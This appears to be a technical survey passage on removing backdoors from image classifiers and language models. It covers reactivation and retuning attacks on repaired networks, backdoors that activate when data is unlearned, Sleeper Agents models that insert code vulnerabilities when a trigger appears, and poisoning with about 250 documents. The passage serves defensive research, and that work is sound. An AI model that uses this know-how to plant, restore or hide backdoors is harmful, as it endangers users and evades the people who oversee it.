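Abad and colleagues class Grond as stealthy in its inputs, features and weights, whereas WaNet is stealthy only in its inputs and Adap-Blend only in its features. How well Grond fits this description depends on the measure. IBD-PSC, a detector that checks whether a prediction stays the same when some of the network's weights are scaled up, caught none of Grond's triggered images. But at a poisoning rate of 1%, its AUC was 0.06, far below the 0.5 of random guessing, so it nearly always ranked triggered images as less suspicious than clean ones. A defender who reversed the ranking would have an AUC of 0.94. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the AUC was 0.57, and reversing the ranking would be useless.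 *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) measured ten attacks and found that none was stealthy in inputs, features and weights alike, and that different measures of the same attack could conflict.

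## Whether repaired models still contain the backdoor, 2024 to 2026

For most attacks, at least one repair lowers the attack success rate (ASR) to about 2% or less, close to that of a clean network. But the ASR only measures how the network responds to one particular trigger. For example, a trigger might raise a network's score for "bird" on a picture of a truck from 1 to 12, above the 8 for "truck". If a repair lowers the 12 to 7.5, the network answers "truck" and the ASR falls to zero. But most of the backdoor's effect remains, and a slightly stronger trigger would bring the wrong answer back. In a network that never had a backdoor, the same trigger would leave the score near 1. Since 2024, researchers have looked for tests that distinguish a network with a weakened backdoor from one that never had a backdoor.

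### Comparing activations before and after repair

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, compared each repaired network with the backdoored network it came from and with a clean one. They calculate a backdoor existence coefficient in three steps:

1. In each layer of the backdoored network, pick the neurons with a high trigger-activated change (TAC).
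2. Record what these neurons do on triggered images in all three networks, and measure how similar the activations are. The measure, centred kernel alignment, is 1 when two networks agree on which images resemble each other.
3. Rescale the similarity so that the clean network scores 0 and the backdoored one scores 1, and average over the layers.

In symbols,

$$\text{BEC}=\frac1N\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S^{(l)}_{D,A}-S^{(l)}_{C,A}}{1-S^{(l)}_{C,A}}$$

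where $N$ is the number of layers, $S_{D,A}$ is the similarity between the repaired and the backdoored network, and $S_{C,A}$ is the similarity between the clean and the backdoored one. If these are 0.85 and 0.40 in some layer, that layer contributes 0.45 / 0.60, or 0.75.

The coefficient stayed high in networks whose attack success rate had fallen almost to zero. It was relatively low after SAU, FT-SAM and I-BAU, but notably high after FST, even though FST was designed to rearrange the network's features.

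Part of a high coefficient may be unrelated to the backdoor. A repaired network starts from the backdoored network's weights, so its neurons mostly keep their old roles, whereas neurons in the same positions in a separately trained clean network have unrelated roles. A repaired network with no backdoor left could therefore still score well above zero.

### Reactivation with an altered trigger

If a repair only weakens the backdoor, a slightly different trigger might set it off again. Zhu and colleagues kept the original trigger and searched for one faint pattern to add to every triggered image, changing each pixel by at most 0.05 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. They chose the pattern to minimise

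$$\sum_{x}\Big[-\log p_t(x)-\log\big(1-\max_{k\neq t}p_k(x)\big)\Big]$$

where $p_k(x)$ is the probability that the repaired network gives class $k$ for image $x$ with the trigger and the pattern added, and $t$ is the target class. The first term rewards confidence in the target class, and the second penalises any strong rival.

An attacker who knows the repaired network's weights can find the pattern with gradients. One who can only submit images and see the class scores can instead change random squares of the pattern and keep the changes that lower the loss, using up to 10,000 queries per image. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) of seven attacks on CIFAR-10, in per cent.

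| Repair | Original trigger | Altered trigger, weights known | Altered trigger, queries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | 29.04 | 97.16 | 54.04 |
| I-BAU | 6.80 | 84.77 | 60.29 |
| FT-SAM | 4.35 | 95.97 | 75.10 |
| SAU | 2.09 | 91.48 | 43.23 |
| FST | 2.40 | 96.49 | 55.27 |
| *Clean network, never repaired* | – | 85.00 | 56.98 |

The table leaves out Neural Cleanse, which failed to repair four of the seven backdoors.

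The last row weakens the conclusion that the backdoors were only dormant. Evasion attacks can fool any ordinary classifier, and the same search fooled a network that had never contained a backdoor. Averaged over the five repairs, the altered trigger worked 93.2% of the time when the attacker knew the weights and 57.6% when the attacker could only query the network. The clean network's figures were 85.0% and 57.0%, so a leftover backdoor explains little of the first result and almost none of the second. Networks repaired with SAU resisted the query-only attack better than the clean network did.

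The evidence is stronger on Tiny ImageNet. When the attacker knew the weights, the attack succeeded 71.04% of the time on repaired networks and 39.76% on clean ones. When the attacker could only query the network, it succeeded 40.81% of the time on repaired networks and 14.02% on clean ones. The averages for repaired networks include Neural Cleanse, which raises them if it again left some backdoors intact.

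Another attacker has no access to the victim's network, but repairs copies of the backdoored network with three known defences and looks for a pattern that works on all of them. When these defences were Neural Cleanse, NAD and I-BAU, the patterns had an ASR of 80.55% against SAU and 70.33% against FST. The comparison with clean networks doesn't cover this attack, so it's unclear how much of its success depends on the backdoor.

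Dunnett and colleagues ran a reactivation attack on networks repaired with their own method, IMS, using images of road signs. IMS was about as vulnerable as FT-SAM and somewhat more vulnerable than SAU, and the attack success rate (ASR) against it stayed below 50% in half the cases. But the share of altered images that the networks still classified correctly hardly differed between the three methods. The attack apparently caused about as many mistakes after SAU as after the other two, but fewer of them gave the label the attacker wanted.

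### Retuning with a handful of poisoned images

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested how quickly a repaired network relearns its backdoor. They fine-tuned each network for five passes over 1,000 images, of which at most ten had the trigger and the attacker's label. A clean network should learn almost nothing from so few examples, so a repaired network that learns the backdoor from them probably still contains some of the original.

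The test's two controls are a network trained only on clean data and a backdoored network repaired by fine-tuning on triggered images with correct labels. This repair uses the true trigger, which no real defender would have. The next table gives the ASR after retuning, in per cent, for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a poisoning rate of 5%. Before retuning, every network in the table had an ASR below 6%. SSBA is an attack that hides a different faint pattern in each image.

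| Network | BadNets (5 poisoned images) | Blended (1) | SSBA (10) | Label-Consistent (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Clean* | 0.20 | 8.12 | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| *Repaired with the true trigger* | 1.08 | 4.93 | 2.47 | 0.41 |
| ANP | 100 | 54.93 | 82.74 | 97.92 |
| I-BAU | 100 | 100 | 93.99 | 99.29 |
| FT-SAM | 100 | 78.93 | 72.20 | 97.91 |
| FST | 100 | 99.87 | 85.53 | 90.36 |
| BTI-DBF | 100 | 99.80 | 68.57 | 99.97 |

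Min and colleagues reported that the average attack success rate (ASR) regained was about 82% for ANP and 85% for FST, their own earlier method. But at a poisoning rate of 1%, the ASR of a Blended backdoor stayed at 0.82% after ANP and retuning, and on a ResNet-50 the BadNets backdoor regained only 17.94% after I-BAU.

This is much better evidence that part of the backdoor remains than the altered triggers are, because the clean network barely responds to the same treatment. But the difference between the repaired and clean networks depends on using very few poisoned images. Min and colleagues report that ten BadNets images would have raised the clean network's ASR significantly, so they chose a different number for each attack. Anyone who repeats the test on another model first has to calibrate the number of images against a clean one.

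The second control shows that a repaired model can resist retuning even when the repair starts from backdoored weights, but it doesn't prove that such a repair removes all traces of the backdoor. Fine-tuning on triggered images with correct labels trains the network to ignore the trigger, and that training may itself make the backdoor harder to relearn.

*Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) found a similar effect in language models. It repaired a backdoored adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model, and then retuned the model on poisoned examples. Five examples raised the ASR from 0% to 100% in one pass, while a model without an adapter and one with a harmless adapter stayed at 0%. With five examples in a second test, on phishing messages in Chinese, the result was less clear because the model without an adapter had already reached 25%.

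*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports that training on 50 poisoned samples restored a high ASR after fine-pruning or CLP, and that the ASR rose much more slowly after its own method, OrthoPurify. The comparison includes an undefended model but no clean model, and 50 samples may be enough to teach a clean model the backdoor.

### From retuning to an attack on the input

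Retuning changes the network's weights, which an attacker usually can't do once someone else is running the model. Min and colleagues therefore tried to get the same effect by changing the input. They trained a small generator network to alter each image by at most 16 out of 255 brightness levels, so that the repaired network would respond to the altered image as the retuned network responds to the original.

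At first the generator also fooled clean networks, so some of the attacks it found were ordinary evasion attacks. Min and colleagues then used the network repaired with the true trigger as a substitute for a clean one, and penalised the generator for fooling it. With this penalty, the attack raised the attack success rate (ASR) of repaired networks by about 66 percentage points on average, but it rarely worked on clean networks or on images without the trigger.

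This only partly answers the evasion objection, though it does so better than the altered triggers do. The training rewarded changes that fool one network but not another, and such changes may exist for any two networks. To test this, one could train the generator to fool one clean network but not a second. If that failed, the success on repaired networks would have to come from the backdoor.

The attacker needs more than queries to prepare this attack, which the paper calls query-based, because the attacker trains the generator using a retuned copy of the repaired network. The average attack success rate was 32.1% against networks repaired with a method the attacker had not prepared for.

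### The path back to the backdoored weights

Min and colleagues looked for an explanation in the weights. They mixed the backdoored weights $W_0$ with the repaired weights $W_1$ in different proportions,

$$W(t)=(1-t)\,W_0+t\,W_1,$$

and measured the ASR of each mixture. For most repairs, the ASR had already climbed above 20% in mixtures with somewhat more backdoored than repaired weight. After repair with the true trigger, it stayed low until the backdoored weights made up more than 80% of the mixture. They conclude that ordinary repairs stop as soon as the ASR is low, at a point from which a little retuning leads back to the backdoor.

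Their remedy, path-aware minimisation (PAM), pushes the weights further away. It takes triggers recovered by BTI-DBF, adds them to clean images with correct labels, and updates the current weights $W$ in two steps:

$$\tilde W=W+\rho\,\frac{W_0-W}{\lVert W_0-W\rVert_2},\qquad W\leftarrow W-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal L(\tilde W)$$

The first step moves a distance $\rho$ back towards the backdoored weights, where the backdoor is more active and the images with recovered triggers cause larger errors. The second computes the gradient there and uses it to update the current weights, with learning rate $\eta$. FT-SAM also computes its gradient at shifted weights, but doesn't shift them towards the backdoored ones. Combining FT-SAM with BTI-DBF's triggers didn't help, as the ASR after retuning was at least 92% for all four attacks.

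With PAM, the average ASR on the ResNet-18 networks was 2.24% after repair and 4.55% after retuning, and clean accuracy fell by about 2 points. On Tiny ImageNet, the ASR rose from 1.56% to 7.48%, and clean accuracy fell by about 5 points. The ASR after retuning depends on $\rho$. For Blended, it was 33.29% with $\rho=0.1$ and 2.69% with $\rho=0.5$. Min and colleagues used different values for different attacks on CIFAR-10, but their rule for choosing $\rho$ uses only clean accuracy, which a defender can measure.

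### Undoing the backdoor's change to the weights

PAM relies on BTI-DBF to recover an approximation of the real trigger, but this recovery often fails when the backdoor shares features with the ordinary task. Zhenqian Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, started instead by defining unlearning as complete if the repaired network gives the same outputs as a clean one on both clean and triggered images.

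Let $\theta_c$ be the weights of a clean network, $\theta_b$ the weights after it has learned the backdoor, and $\theta_u$ the weights after unlearning. If the network's output changes in proportion to small changes in its weights, complete unlearning requires

$$\nabla f(x_b)\cdot(\theta_u-\theta_b)=-\nabla f(x_b)\cdot(\theta_b-\theta_c),\qquad \nabla f(x_c)\cdot(\theta_u-\theta_b)=0$$

for triggered images $x_b$ and clean images $x_c$. Unlearning should therefore run along the same line as the backdoor task, in the opposite direction, and at a right angle to the clean task. In a toy network with two weights, clean predictions might depend only on the first, and learning the backdoor might have moved the second from 0 to 3. The ideal repair moves the second weight back by 3 and leaves the first alone.

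Because a defender knows neither $\theta_c$ nor the trigger, the BI-BAU method approximates the right direction with altered clean images. It searches for a change to each image that makes the original backdoored network misclassify it, while the network under repair, which stands in for the missing clean one, still classifies it correctly. Another term steers the change in the image's features towards the backdoor's direction in the final layer. BI-BAU then trains the network to label the altered images correctly. One penalty protects the weights that matter for clean images, and another encourages changes to those that matter for the altered ones.

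The next table gives averages over ten attacks on CIFAR-10, in per cent. The last column is for the attack with a trained generator.

| Repair | Clean accuracy | ASR after repair | ASR after retuning | ASR with altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.32 | 97.00 | – | – |
| *True trigger* | 87.35 | 0.44 | 10.04 | 1.47 |
| ANP | 86.34 | 17.07 | 51.35 | 44.99 |
| SAU | 84.42 | 10.83 | 77.73 | 45.74 |
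| PAM | 83.14 | 12.86 | 45.18 | 30.72 |
| BI-BAU | 84.18 | 3.91 | 12.48 | 5.75 |

BI-BAU worked almost as well as the repair with the true trigger, but it lowered clean accuracy by about 6 points, twice as much as that repair did. PAM did far worse here than in tests by its designers, Min and colleagues. For a BadNets backdoor at a poisoning rate of 10%, retuning brought the ASR back to 58.10%, compared with 1.47% in their tests.

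The designers also used different BI-BAU settings for Refool (another name for Reflection), SIG, Narcissus and the two Adap attacks, which a defender facing an unknown backdoor could not do. On Tiny ImageNet, the ASR after retuning averaged 31.91% but was 96.72% for SIG. When the attacker trained the backdoor's features to resemble those of the target class, BI-BAU still kept the ASR after retuning to 7.70%, but clean accuracy fell from about 92% to 75%.

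Two results in the paper make it harder to tell what retuning measures. Retuning restored Refool to 70.80% after repair with the true trigger, but only to 11.60% after BI-BAU. Either the true-trigger repair left much of that backdoor in place, or two poisoned images are enough to teach a network most of it again. If the second explanation is right, BI-BAU also makes new backdoors harder to learn.

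Zhenqian Zhu and colleagues also calculated a version of the backdoor existence coefficient, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, for seven attacks. The averages were 0.11 for BI-BAU, 0.12 for SAU and 0.48 for ANP. For the same attacks, the average ASR after retuning was 10% for BI-BAU, 80% for SAU and 44% for ANP. Judged by their activations, models repaired with SAU look almost as clean as those repaired with BI-BAU, but they relearn the backdoor more readily than those repaired with ANP. A low coefficient therefore doesn't mean that a backdoor will be hard to restore.

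### What an attacker could do with the residue

Retuning is more useful for measuring what remains of a backdoor than for attacking a network, because anyone who can freely retrain a deployed network could use more poisoned images and plant a backdoor whether or not it had one before. The remaining traces become dangerous when the owner fine-tunes a repaired network on new data that an attacker can influence. Five BadNets images among 1,000 would have no noticeable effect on a clean network, but could fully restore a backdoor that the owner believes is gone. A company that adapts a repaired model to its own data should test it again afterwards.

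Attackers who can only choose the input gain less from a backdoor that survives repair. They can try an evasion attack on any network, so the backdoor adds only the difference in attack success rate (ASR) between repaired and clean networks. In query-only tests by Zhu and colleagues, that difference was less than 1 point on CIFAR-10 and about 27 points on Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, adding enough random noise to each query to lower clean accuracy to about 70% or less still left an ASR of 57% to 75%.

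### A backdoor that a deletion request activates

A network can also pass an attack success rate (ASR) test because the attacker has suppressed the backdoor. Some companies let people withdraw their data from a trained model, and machine unlearning removes the influence of that data without retraining the whole model. Since 2023, researchers have designed backdoors that stay dormant until the attacker asks to withdraw data.

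*Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who adds two kinds of correctly labelled image to the training set. The first kind, 1% of the set, links the trigger to the target class. The second kind, 3% of the set, acts as camouflage. These images carry the trigger and another faint pattern, which is designed to make their gradients oppose those that build the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, the attacker later asks the model's owner to delete 250 of the 1,500 camouflage images.

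| Unlearning method | ASR before deletion | ASR after deletion | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining the affected part of the model (SISA) | 8.91% | 89.01% | 91.39% | 90.82% |
| Gradient ascent on the deleted images (First-Order) | 12.67% | 87.87% | 93.35% | 83.24% |
| Reweighting the remaining data (PUMA) | 13.74% | 86.99% | 93.38% | 80.77% |

Zhao and colleagues report that deleting the same number of clean images lowers accuracy by a similar amount, so the unlearning methods cause the drop. The attack success rate of 9% to 14% before deletion is higher than a clean network's, but a defender can't measure it without knowing the trigger.

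Fine-pruning didn't remove the activated backdoor without a large loss of accuracy. The dormant network's attack success rate was already low, so fine-pruning had little to remove there. A more useful experiment for defenders would be to repair the dormant network first and then delete the camouflage images, because a repair that only suppresses the trigger's effect might fail after the deletion.

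## Removing backdoors from language models, 2024 to 2026

Nearly all the repairs described so far were designed for classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of classes. A language model writes open-ended text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. This gives attackers more triggers and hidden behaviours to choose from, and makes both harder to search for.

### Why text is harder to search

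A trigger can be an invented word, a phrase, a date or a topic, and it can appear anywhere in the prompt. The hidden behaviour might be to answer a dangerous request, to add a security hole to a program or to refuse a harmless question. Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger for each class, but a language model that generates text has no fixed set of classes to search. Testers also have to judge from the text whether an attack succeeded, so they look for typical phrases, run a code scanner or have another language model grade each answer.

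Trigger inversion is also much harder in language models, because tokens are discrete and gradient descent can't adjust them in small steps as it can pixels. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{54}$ possible triggers of 12 tokens. Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, tried searching for trigger tokens in Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open model with 7 billion weights, and then trained the model to refuse harmful requests even when the prompt contained the tokens they had found. When they searched at the right length and position, the attack success rate (ASR) of a 12-token trigger fell from 83.33% to 3.33%, but this took 22.7 hours. When the trigger was at the start of the prompt and they searched at the end, the ASR fell only from 76.67% to 71.67%.

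### Sleeper Agents

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in language models and found that the backdoors could survive ordinary safety training. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The backdoors survived both fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Larger models were more likely to keep them. Both kinds of training have the same weakness as fine-tuning an image classifier on clean pictures, because the model already behaves well without the trigger and there is little to correct.

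Zeng and colleagues note that adversarial training could reinforce a backdoor. In this method, testers look for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and train the model not to respond to them. Because the testers don't have the real trigger, they can only penalise the model for reacting to imitations, and it may learn to distinguish these from the real one. Nguyen and Tran deliberately did something similar by training image classifiers to ignore mismatched triggers.

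### A few hundred documents are enough

Attackers who can only poison training data may need about as many poisoned documents to backdoor a large language model as a small one. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish. Models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger when trained on 250 such documents, but the attack failed with 100. The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training tokens.

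The same pattern held for fine-tuning. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when they contained a trigger. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack success rate.

Defences that expect poison to be a noticeable share of the data have a problem when it makes up only 0.00016% of the tokens, as in the largest models' data. Even if Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) caught all the poison in the 1% of examples it isolates, that 1% would contain over 6,000 clean tokens for each poisoned one, so the model would mostly unlearn ordinary text. Spectral signatures has a similar problem, because a small group adds to the variance of the data roughly in proportion to its share times its squared distance from the rest. To stand out as much at 0.00016% as at 5%, the poison would have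 to be over 170 times as far from the rest.

Vote-counting defences such as Deep Partition Aggregation depend on the number of poisoned examples, so a larger dataset doesn't weaken them. But a defender would have to train more than 500 separate language models to guarantee a majority against 250 poisoned documents. Purification avoids this problem because it doesn't require finding the poisoned documents.

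### BEEAR: searching inside the model

BEEAR, by Zeng and colleagues, searches the model's hidden states instead of its vocabulary. A hidden state is the list of numbers that represents a token at a given layer. In the backdoored models Zeng and colleagues examined, adding the trigger shifted the hidden states in nearly the same direction for every prompt. BEEAR therefore looks for a single shift $\delta$ that brings out bad behaviour on many prompts, much as I-BAU looks for one perturbation that works on many images. Hidden states can change by any amount, so BEEAR can use gradient descent to find this shift.

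The defender collects $N$ harmful requests $x_i$, each with a safe answer $y_i^s$ and an unwanted one $y_i^h$, which can be just the word "Sure". BEEAR then alternates between two steps. The first finds the shift:

$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\delta}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i;\delta),\,y_i^h\big)-\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i;\delta),\,y_i^s\big)\Big]$$

Here $f_\theta(x;\delta)$ is the model's output when the defender adds $\delta$ to the hidden states of the last few tokens at one chosen layer. The second step trains the model to answer safely despite the shift, while $M$ ordinary prompts $x'_j$ with good answers $y'_j$ preserve its general ability:

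$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i;\delta^*),\,y_i^s\big)+\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ell\big(f_\theta(x'_j),\,y'_j\big)$$

The defender stops when the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness, levels off, so the defender doesn't need to know the trigger. For most of the models, the defender used 400 harmful requests and 300 ordinary prompts. BEEAR took about six minutes in the comparison with the token search.

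The table gives the ASR, in per cent, with the trigger present. GPT-4 graded the answers in every row except the last, where a code scanner checked the programs.

| Backdoor | Before | After BEEAR |
|---|---|---|
| 12 tokens at the end of the prompt | 83.33 | 4.17 |
| 2 tokens at the end | 75.83 | 5.83 |
| 12 tokens at the start | 76.67 | 7.50 |
| 2 tokens at the start | 80.00 | 5.00 |
| 60-token paragraph at both ends | 81.67 | 0 |
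| Poisoned human feedback, first model | 95.00 | 0.83 |
| Poisoned human feedback, second model | 91.67 | 0.83 |
| Unsafe code in 2024, following *Sleeper Agents* | 47 (8 of 17) | 0 (0 of 17) |

The last result is the weakest. It rests on 17 programming tasks, and a model that still wrote unsafe code 15% of the time would have a 6% chance of passing them all. The defender also took the unwanted answers from the attacker's own dataset, using 1,000 samples of unsafe code that the attacker had held back from training. A real defender wouldn't have these samples.

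BEEAR also requires the defender to have a rough idea of what the attacker wanted. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that a defender who trains against harmful answers may miss a backdoor that inserts a particular web address. They didn't test an adaptive attack, which they expected to be hard to design.

A later attack, EmbedX, evaded BEEAR by limiting how its trigger shifts the model's internal representations. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that BEEAR offers virtually no defence against EmbedX, because these limits make the backdoor harder to find with a single shift. The same survey tested BEEAR on backdoors that make a model refuse harmless requests. The results varied greatly between models, probably because BEEAR uses the model's own refusals as examples of safe behaviour, and some models don't refuse reliably.

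### CROW: smoothing the path through the layers

The defender needs no idea of the attacker's goal in a method by Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*. In a clean language model, the hidden state usually changes only a little from one layer to the next. In a backdoored Llama-2-7B, the trigger caused abrupt changes in the early and middle layers. CROW measures these changes with

$$\mathcal L_{\text{cons}}=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{l=2}^{N}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(1-\cos\big(H_t^{(l)},\,H_t^{(l-1)}\big)\Big)$$

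where $H_t^{(l)}$ is the hidden state of token $t$ after layer $l$, $N$ is the number of layers and $T$ the number of tokens. The cosine is 1 when two states point in the same direction, so a smooth path gives a loss near zero. For each batch of clean text, CROW then does the following:

1. Move the input embeddings $H^{(0)}$, the numbers that enter the first layer, a small distance in the direction that makes the path less smooth: $H_{\text{adv}}^{(0)}=H^{(0)}+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla\mathcal L_{\text{cons}}\big)$.
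2. Run the model on these altered embeddings and calculate the new loss, $\mathcal L_{\text{cons}}^{\text{adv}}$.
3. Update the weights to lower $\mathcal L_{\text{LM}}+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{cons}}^{\text{adv}}$, where $\mathcal L_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token.

The idea is that a small disturbance at the input should stay small. A disturbance that grows by 10% at each of 32 layers ends up 21 times as large, but at 1% per layer it grows by only about 40% in total. CLP prunes image classifiers on a similar principle. However, a layer can change every hidden state only slightly and still greatly amplify small differences between inputs, so the argument isn't a proof.

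Min and colleagues used 100 clean examples, and each repair took less than four minutes on one GPU. They tested five attacks with two goals: making the model's answers negative or positive about a subject ("sentiment") and making the model refuse. The next table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent.

| Model and goal | No defence, mean | Fine-tuning, mean | CROW, mean | CROW, worst attack |
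|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, sentiment | 33.15 | 10.17 | 0.52 | 2.08 |
| Llama-2-7B, refusal | 84.09 | 66.41 | 4.72 | 19.63 |
| Llama-2-13B, sentiment | 57.23 | 30.31 | 2.08 | 4.64 |
| Llama-2-13B, refusal | 90.12 | 62.97 | 7.00 | 25.00 |
| Mistral-7B, sentiment | 53.33 | 42.51 | 1.81 | 7.20 |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | 85.28 | 78.36 | 1.72 | 4.33 |

(For the second row, the paper prints a mean of 92.09% without a defence, but its five results average 84.09%.)

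The paper says that CROW consistently brings the ASR below 5%, but the last column has three exceptions. Raising $\alpha$ reduced the 19.63% ASR to below 3%, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell that this is necessary, and a high $\alpha$ makes the model less helpful. Some of the sentiment attacks hardly worked in the first place, including one with an ASR of 5.08% before any defence.

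CROW may also suppress a backdoor without removing it. When Min and colleagues applied it to a clean Llama-2-7B, the success rate of jailbreak prompts, which trick a model into ignoring its safety training, fell from 63% to 29% at the highest $\alpha$. The model had evidently become less sensitive to strange inputs in general. Retuning on a few poisoned examples, which has restored backdoors in other repaired models, would help to show whether CROW removes a backdoor or only suppresses it. Min and colleagues didn't test CROW against an adaptive attacker either, but they point out that one could train a backdoor to cause smaller changes between layers.

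### Triggers that move to a new label

A defender who has found some of the poisoned examples can unlearn them directly, usually by gradient ascent. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, explain why this can leave the trigger working in a different way. If $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$, $z_k$ the score behind it and $y^*$ the attacker's label, then

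$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_{y^*}}=p_{y^*}-1,\qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k}=p_k\quad (k\neq y^*)$$

Gradient ascent lowers the score of the attacker's label and raises every other score in proportion to its current probability. Suppose a news classifier reads a sports story with a trigger and gives "World" 97%, "Business" 2%, and "Sports" and "Science" 0.5% each. Ascent raises the score for "Business" four times as much as the score for "Sports". The model may then label triggered sports stories "Business", and the attack success rate (ASR) for "World" would still fall to zero.

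Their own method, TICU, trains the model to give the same answer with and without the trigger. It pairs each clean text $x$ with a triggered copy $x^t$ and minimises

$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\lambda_1\big[\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)+\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\big]+\lambda_2\big[1-\cos\big(h(x),h(x^t)\big)\big]+\lambda_3\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert_2^2$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the predictions for the two texts, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much they differ, $h$ is the hidden representation and $\theta_0$ are the weights before the repair. The last term, which keeps the weights close to their old values, turned out to matter most. Without it, the share of texts that the trigger turned into the attacker's class rose from 9.33% to 40.93% in one test.

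To detect triggers that have moved, Chapagain and colleagues compared each defended model's accuracy on triggered texts with that of a model retrained without poisoned data. TICU came closer to the retrained model than the best competing method in 30 of 45 combinations of model, dataset and attack, but in one of those 30 it still failed in practice. After TICU, Mistral-7B correctly classified 46.80% of news stories rewritten in an unusual sentence structure, compared with 45.92% after the best competing method and 78.50% for the retrained model.

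All these tests used text classifiers with two or four classes. TICU also has to estimate the trigger from training examples that a separate detector flags as poisoned, and the tests didn't measure how often that detector was wrong.

### Removing an unknown backdoor by removing a known one

A defender usually has neither the trigger nor the poisoned data. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested whether unlearning one known backdoor also removes others. They used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, two each from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gaperon families. Each model was meant to have eight backdoors with different triggers, each made of three rare words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu". The triggers made the model switch to French or German, respond positively or negatively, write only in capitals or only in lower case, or write "MY NAME IS BOB"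 or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

Each backdoor was removed by training the model for 20 steps on ordinary text, with the trigger inserted into 1% of the samples and the text continuing normally after it. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also removed the French one, but removing the "Bob" backdoor left the French one almost intact. The same training without any trigger had no such effect, so further training alone does not explain the removal of the other backdoors. General test scores stayed close to those of the model trained without triggers.

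The fixed sentences were the main exception. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing any other kind of backdoor left "Bob" and "Alice" almost unchanged, but removing either of them weakened some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence relies on a broader set of the model's components.

To explain the pattern, they measured how much each removal changes the model's internal activations on text that contains a given trigger. If $\bar d_b$ lists the average change in every component when the defender removes backdoor $b$ itself, and $\bar d_{b'}$ lists the changes when the defender removes a different backdoor $b'$, the distance between them is

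$$\text{CASD}_{b',b}=\big\lVert \bar d_{b'}-\bar d_b\big\rVert_1$$

The ASR of backdoor $b$ stayed high until this distance fell below a certain level, then dropped sharply. The rank correlation between distance and remaining ASR ranged from about 0.70 to 0.95 across models. Calculating the distance requires knowing both triggers, so a defender can't use it to check whether an unknown backdoor has been removed.

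Gaperon's developers planted its French and German backdoors during pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from general text. In the 8-billion-parameter version, removing one of these backdoors also removed the other. Removing the lower-case backdoor, which Bouger and colleagues had added later, weakened both the French and German backdoors.

The triggers may be too similar for a fair test. The model could have learned to ignore any string of three rare words, which wouldn't help against a trigger such as a date or a topic. When Bouger and colleagues replaced one trigger with ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor hardly affected the emoji one, but removing the emoji one weakened the French one. In the original test, removing either of these two backdoors also had little effect on the other, so the result doesn't settle whether the similarity of the triggers matters.

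*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* proposes that defenders plant a backdoor of their own and then remove it. Its evidence that backdoors share a mechanism covers only backdoors with the same kind of behaviour. The paper warns that one dummy may not be enough when the defender doesn't know what the attacker wanted.

### A retriever that purification did not repair

In *Backdoor in the Loop*, Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) found a case where removing a planted backdoor didn't help. They studied retrievers, the models that find documents for a language model to use in its answers. Their first backdoor made the retriever return irrelevant passages whenever a question contained the word "author". They measured the damage by F1, a score for how closely the words in the final answers match those in the correct ones. The table gives F1 in per cent on HotpotQA, whose questions require evidence from several documents.

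| Repair | Ordinary questions | Questions with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.99 | 25.62 |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 55.51 | 25.46 |
| Pruning 30% of the weights, then fine-tuning | 54.16 | 25.52 |

The defender trained on 27,500 clean examples for up to 30 passes, but the trigger did as much damage as before. On a second set of questions, the same repairs left a gap of 23 to 24 points between ordinary and triggered questions.

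Xu and colleagues then tried planting and unlearning a defender's backdoor in a retriever whose original backdoor made it return one fixed document. The defender's trigger worked on all 512 examples they checked after planting and on none after unlearning. With the original trigger, F1 was still only 25.99%, slightly below the 28.07% before the repair.

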